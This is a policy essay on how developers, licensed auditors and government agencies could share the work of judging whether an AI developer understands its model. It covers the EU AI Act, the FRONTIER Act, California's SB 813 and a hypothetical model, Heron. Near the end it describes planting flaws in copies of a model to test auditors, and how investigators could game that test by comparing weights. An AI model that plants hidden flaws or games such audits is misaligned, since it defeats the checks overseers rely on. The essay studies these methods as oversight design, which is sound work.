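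Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before joining a company they regulated, are less well justified than their popularity suggests. They could prevent an official from trading an approval for a job. But if the prospect of a later job encourages officials to be skilled and strict, a long ban would remove that incentive and make it harder to recruit scarce researchers. A short ban on joining a developer whose model the official had just assessed would address the most obvious conflict of interest with fewer of these drawbacks.

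Case studies give some support for having agencies publish their reasons. The legal scholar Steven Croley found that when agencies have to announce proposed rules and invite comments, weaker groups can follow and challenge what the agencies do. Research on the early twentieth century found that American legislators were more likely to change their usual votes after journalists exposed a problem. Neither finding is about approvals of technical products. Still, an outside researcher can criticise a bad argument about a model only if the agency publishes the argument.

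Evidence on expertise is more directly relevant. Bank examiners with better training and more experience tended to be stricter, and Moss and Carpenter cite a study of three public health agencies that gained independence partly by building scientific competence. Kwak also suggests giving someone inside an agency the job of arguing against the prevailing view. That might have helped at the New York Fed, if managers could not edit out the objections.

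Appeals to a court can expose decisions with little evidence behind them, and judges with lifetime appointments are probably harder to influence than regulators. But a court can act only after the agency has decided, and only if someone with the legal right to sue brings a case. A developer would have the money and the motive to appeal a refusal. If the agency wrongly approved a model, the people the model might harm would usually not know there was anything to appeal. An agency that wanted to avoid losing in court would therefore have a reason to approve doubtful cases, unless the law also let someone challenge its approvals.

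## How could the three share the work?

Before anyone can appeal a decision, someone has to set the test, gather the evidence, reach a verdict and pay for the work. These jobs do not all have to go to the same body. Legislators, companies and academics have proposed several ways to divide them. Nobody designed these schemes to judge whether a developer understands its model, but a legislature could adapt most of them.

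| Design | Sets the test | Gathers the evidence | Decides | Pays | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most high-risk uses | The law and technical standards | Developer | Developer | Developer | National authorities, afterwards |
| EU, notified body | The law and technical standards | Developer, then notified body | Notified body | Developer | National authorities |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable models | Developer, within the Code | Developer and outside evaluators | Developer | Developer | AI Office, afterwards |
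| US FRONTIER Act, biggest developers | Licensed verifier, under agency rules | Verifier | Developer | Developer | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body | The body | Developer, at first | Industry | Federal supervisor |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets the goal, a private regulator the method | Private regulator | Private regulator | Developer | Government, through licences |

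### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for general-purpose models. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, the company that makes the system checks it against the law and declares that it complies, which the Act calls internal control. Makers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can use internal control only if they fully follow official technical standards. Otherwise a notified body, the kind of private certifier that PIP hired for its breast implants, must assess the system. AI inside a medical device or similar product goes through whatever assessment the product already needs.

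The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company can also avoid most of the duties for a system in a listed area if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk and documents its reasons.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. Under the Code, a developer whose model could pose serious risks must test it and also have qualified independent evaluators test it.

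This duty has two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also skip them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

To use the exception for safe models, a developer must know enough about the earlier model to compare the new one with it. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about any model it built itself, though a judge of understanding would want to test something close to that assumption. The developer also makes the first judgement that the new model is no more dangerous than the earlier one. In March, METR rejected Anthropic's similar argument that Opus 4.6 would be aligned because it resembled the previous model.

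The developer then sends the AI Office a report, but can release the model without waiting for approval. The Office can fine the developer or have the model withdrawn after release, but only if it notices a problem.

### When companies decide whether a rule covers them

New York City has an audit rule that leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check whether the results differ by sex, race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. But the rule covers only software that carries more weight than any other factor or that can override human judgement. An employer that decides its software does neither doesn't have to publish anything.

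In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues published *Null Compliance*, a study in which 155 student investigators searched for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided the rule did not cover it, or might have ignored the rule.

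New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

So few companies develop frontier AI that an agency could list the ones a law covers. Keeping track of their models would be harder, because developers change them constantly and would prefer to describe most changes as minor. If the law required a new assessment only after a significant change, the developer should not decide what counts as significant.

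### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create two kinds of outside judge, and the developer would choose and pay both.

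Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework. They would hire a third party every year to check whether they had followed it. A company with a poor framework could pass this audit by following it.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an independent verification organisation, or verifier, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard does not cover whether the developer can explain the model. But a verifier would propose its own methods when it applied to the Department of Commerce for a licence, so it could include tests of the developer's understanding. The department could also require every verifier to include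 such tests.

The verifier would have a right to access unredacted records, systems and staff, including those involved in using models internally. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it planned to address the criticisms, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. The government would receive that opinion too.

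If the verifier still thought the safeguards inadequate, the developer could probably continue. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but none specifically for rejecting a verifier's advice. The department could order another assessment, and its regulations might require some corrections. The bill gives the government a clear power to stop a model only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to report such a risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Even a serious misunderstanding of the model would not meet that test without signs of imminent danger.

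The emergency power would have more safeguards than the government observed in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would need written reasons, which the Secretary would publish with some redactions. It would expire after 90 days unless renewed, and a court could review it. The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials could still act on other grounds.

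The verifier would have mixed incentives. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. This gives it a reason to check carefully, but also to recommend more corrections than necessary. Nobody could sue it over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Arthur Andersen and TÜV Rheinland had no such protection. The immunity might attract more organisations to a field that badly needs them, but the verifier would face less serious consequences for a false pass.

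The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department could raise this threshold but not lower it. If better training methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

The bill is far from certain to pass. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee vote that month and, after the attack on Hugging Face, wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act did pass, it would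 override state laws that impose their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, report incidents or undergo outside audits, probably including much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a new body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Developers would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would create benchmarks for abilities in sensitive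 areas such as cybersecurity. It would therefore start by measuring what models can do, as most government testers already have.

A writer in Lawfare had proposed the idea in April, and Google adopted it in a policy framework in June. Three days after Hassabis published his essay in July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis had talked with the White House, European officials and competing developers. He told Axios that the other leading developers agreed at a high level, and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

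The accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September was looser. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia committed their companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and independent external auditors. An independent committee would review the findings. The accord divides the work to some extent, but it is voluntary.

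Anthropic has proposed giving outside judges more power. In 2024 it wanted to experiment with third-party testing before anyone set the standards. By June 2026, according to *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei wanted an agency like the FAA and mandatory third-party testing, with the power to block or reverse a release. Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, evaluators would also publish reviews of each developer's risk report, much as METR has done.

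Under an industry fund, no single developer can dismiss the judge. But an AI body would depend on a handful of companies for its money, its access and many of its experts, whereas FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can upset any one of them without much risk. FINRA's record is also mixed. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed several chances to investigate a huge fraud by the financier Allen Stanford. The SEC, a government agency, had also been slow to act on that fraud, so the case is not strong evidence that public regulators do better.

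Cooperation between competitors may also cause legal trouble. Lau and colleagues report that after several companies backed a slower pace of development in September, four subscribers to their chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law. A standards body that could delay a competitor's model would be legally safer if Congress created it.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more competitive arrangement in their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

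This scheme could suit a field in which the best methods are still changing. One regulator might rely on predictions, another on planted flaws, and the government would not have to decide in advance which was better. But companies would have a reason to choose a lenient regulator, so the scheme works only if the government can measure the results. It could count accidents to measure the safety of self-driving cars, but it could not easily measure understanding, because there is no agreed way to do so.

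California has moved part of the way towards private verification. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill's safety requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used the model in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

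On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary framework for outside assessments (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the first in the nation). By January 2028, a state agency must work out how auditors can apply to become independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California's rules would differ from the national and international standards still in development.

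An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to write the standards. The later text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, requires a verifier to have expertise in assessing risks and in "identifying the metrics and methodologies" to assess them. The state would then certify people who choose their own tests. That may be sensible while the science is immature, but two certified verifiers could apply quite different standards to the same model.

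### One model through a divided procedure

Suppose a developer wants to release Heron, an imaginary model that can work for days on a customer's computers. A law requires the developer to show that it adequately understands the model, and an agency has decided that the law covers Heron.

The developer writes the account of the model because nobody else knows enough. It describes the whole system, including the safeguards, and acknowledges what it cannot explain. It also makes predictions, such as how often Heron will help an attacker who spreads a request over several sessions, and how this will change if someone suppresses a particular feature. The developer files the account with the agency before learning anything about the tests. The developer can correct mistakes later, but the agency keeps the original.

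The agency assigns an auditor for a fixed term and pays it from a levy on all frontier developers, an arrangement based on the Gujarat experiment. The auditor works with Heron's weights on the developer's premises. It checks the predictions on inputs it chooses and repeats the main analyses on a copy of Heron with random weights. It then makes 60 more copies of Heron, trains a flaw into 40 of them, and asks the developer's investigators to find out which copies are flawed and how.

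They find 36 of the 40 flaws and wrongly accuse 3 of the 20 innocent copies. A detection rate of 90 percent sounds good, and even the 95 percent lower bound is about 79 percent. But the average hides an important difference:

| Planted flaw | Found | 95 percent lower bound on detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visible within one session | 30 of 30 | 90% |
| Visible only across several sessions | 6 of 10 | 30% |

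The agency considers these results together with the predictions, since a team can find flaws without being able to explain them. Most predictions about single sessions were right, but most about longer work were wrong. The agency therefore allows Heron to work on tasks that fit in one session, but not to keep notes between sessions. It publishes its reasons with the auditor's report and the developer's reply, leaving out only details that would help attackers or competitors.

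### Where the procedure could fail

The developer could write an account too vague to be wrong, such as "Heron generally refuses harmful requests," which would be true of almost any commercial model. The auditor needs the right to send back a vague account, and the agency should treat a refusal to make predictions as evidence that the developer doesn't understand its model.

The investigators could also cheat on the planted flaws without understanding anything. They have the original Heron, so they could compare its weights with each copy's to see what had changed. The auditor can make this harder by giving the innocent copies harmless extra training, so that every copy differs from the original, and by keeping the original away from the investigators during the test. The auditor would have to check that the extra training had not introduced flaws of its own.

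The auditor might not think of the right flaws. If all 40 had been visible within one session, the investigators would probably have found every one, which would have given a lower bound of about 93 percent. The agency would then have had less reason to stop Heron keeping notes between sessions. The agency could reduce this risk by asking several outside groups to suggest flaws confidentially, but flaws that nobody thought of would still be missing.

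An overworked agency might also sign whatever the auditor recommended, much as the FAA left the review of MCAS to Boeing's unit. To avoid this, it would need enough researchers to repeat a few experiments in every case. The developer might also retrain Heron a few weeks after the decision. The agency itself should set the criteria for when a new assessment is required, and check a sample of the changes that the developer calls minor. Otherwise, like New York City, it could be unable to tell a company the rule doesn't cover from one that is ignoring it.

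### When the auditor and the developer disagree

The developer might object that the flaws across several sessions were artificial, and that its investigators would have found more of them if they had been natural. It might also claim that the auditor trained two of the copies badly, so their flaws never appeared. A second auditor can settle the claim about the copies by running them again, but nobody can test the objection about natural flaws this way because there is no representative collection of them.

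The agency then has to decide under uncertainty, and a law should set its default. For the most dangerous uses, the agency could refuse approval unless the developer had answered the objection. For other uses, it could approve with limits and monitor the results. The FRONTIER Act's written exchange, which takes at most 21 days, would also work here if a decision followed it.

The law also needs to cover what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a developer can get its model approved by sending more material than the agency can read in time. If it counts as refusal, an understaffed or hostile agency can block a model without giving reasons. The law could let the developer go to court to force a decision, but bar it from releasing a dangerous model in the meantime.

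The agency and the auditor may also disagree. If the agency approves Heron against the auditor's advice, the published report will show the disagreement. The law could also let the auditor ask an independent panel to review the approval, so that the developer isn't the only one who can appeal.

### Changing the division with the danger

A model that sorts customers' emails doesn't need the whole procedure. Its developer could certify itself and publish its account, while the agency checked a random sample. For a model that handles medical advice, an assigned auditor's approval might be enough unless someone disputed it. The agency could decide only on uses in which a failure might kill many people or be impossible to reverse, such as controlling a power grid or automating AI research. The requirement would have to cover internal use, because a developer can automate its research without releasing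 anything.

This would meet Newsom's objection to SB 1047 better than a rule based only on size. But a general-purpose model has no single use. A customer could connect the email model to an industrial control system without the developer ever knowing. An approval for limited uses therefore depends on whether the developer can enforce those limits through its software and contracts. A developer that publishes the weights can't enforce them, so the agency should judge that model by the most dangerous thing people could realistically do with it.

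### Cost, delay, responsibility and size

Outside assessment is expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Under Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, an audit deep enough for serious interpretability work costs several million dollars a year. The largest developers can afford that. At $5 million a year, three years of audits would cost $15 million, or 0.15 percent of the $10 billion that a developer must spend to fall into the FRONTIER Act's highest category. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious limit, since audits would take some of them away from research that might make models easier to understand.

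Delay can be harmful too, particularly if the new model is safer than the one it would replace, or if foreign competitors do not wait. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids delay by making assessment continuous instead of a condition of each release, but this means a model could be in use for months before a verifier reported on it. If the auditor started during training, it could do much of the work before the developer was ready to release. Deadlines would also help, as long as nobody used them as a reason to skip the difficult experiments. The agency could also approve an urgent safety improvement first and examine it fully afterwards.

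When three bodies share a decision, each can blame the others. Boeing could point to the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX, and the FAA could point to Boeing's incomplete documents. A law can reduce this problem by making the developer answer for the truth of its account, the auditor for the quality of its tests, and the agency for the verdict. The developer should also remain liable for harm its model causes, even after the agency approves it, because the developer knows the most and earns the profits. But a jury might be reluctant to punish a company for releasing a model that the government had approved.

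Heavy requirements could also protect the largest companies from competition, because those companies can spread the cost over more customers and their staff would probably help write the standards. To avoid this, the FRONTIER Act applies its strictest duties only to very large developers, although a smaller company could also build a dangerous model. A small developer that does not understand a dangerous model poses the same risk to the public as a large one, so it would make more sense to help pay for the assessment than to lower the standard. A levy based on revenue would be fairer, and the agency could lend small developers computing power and auditing tools.
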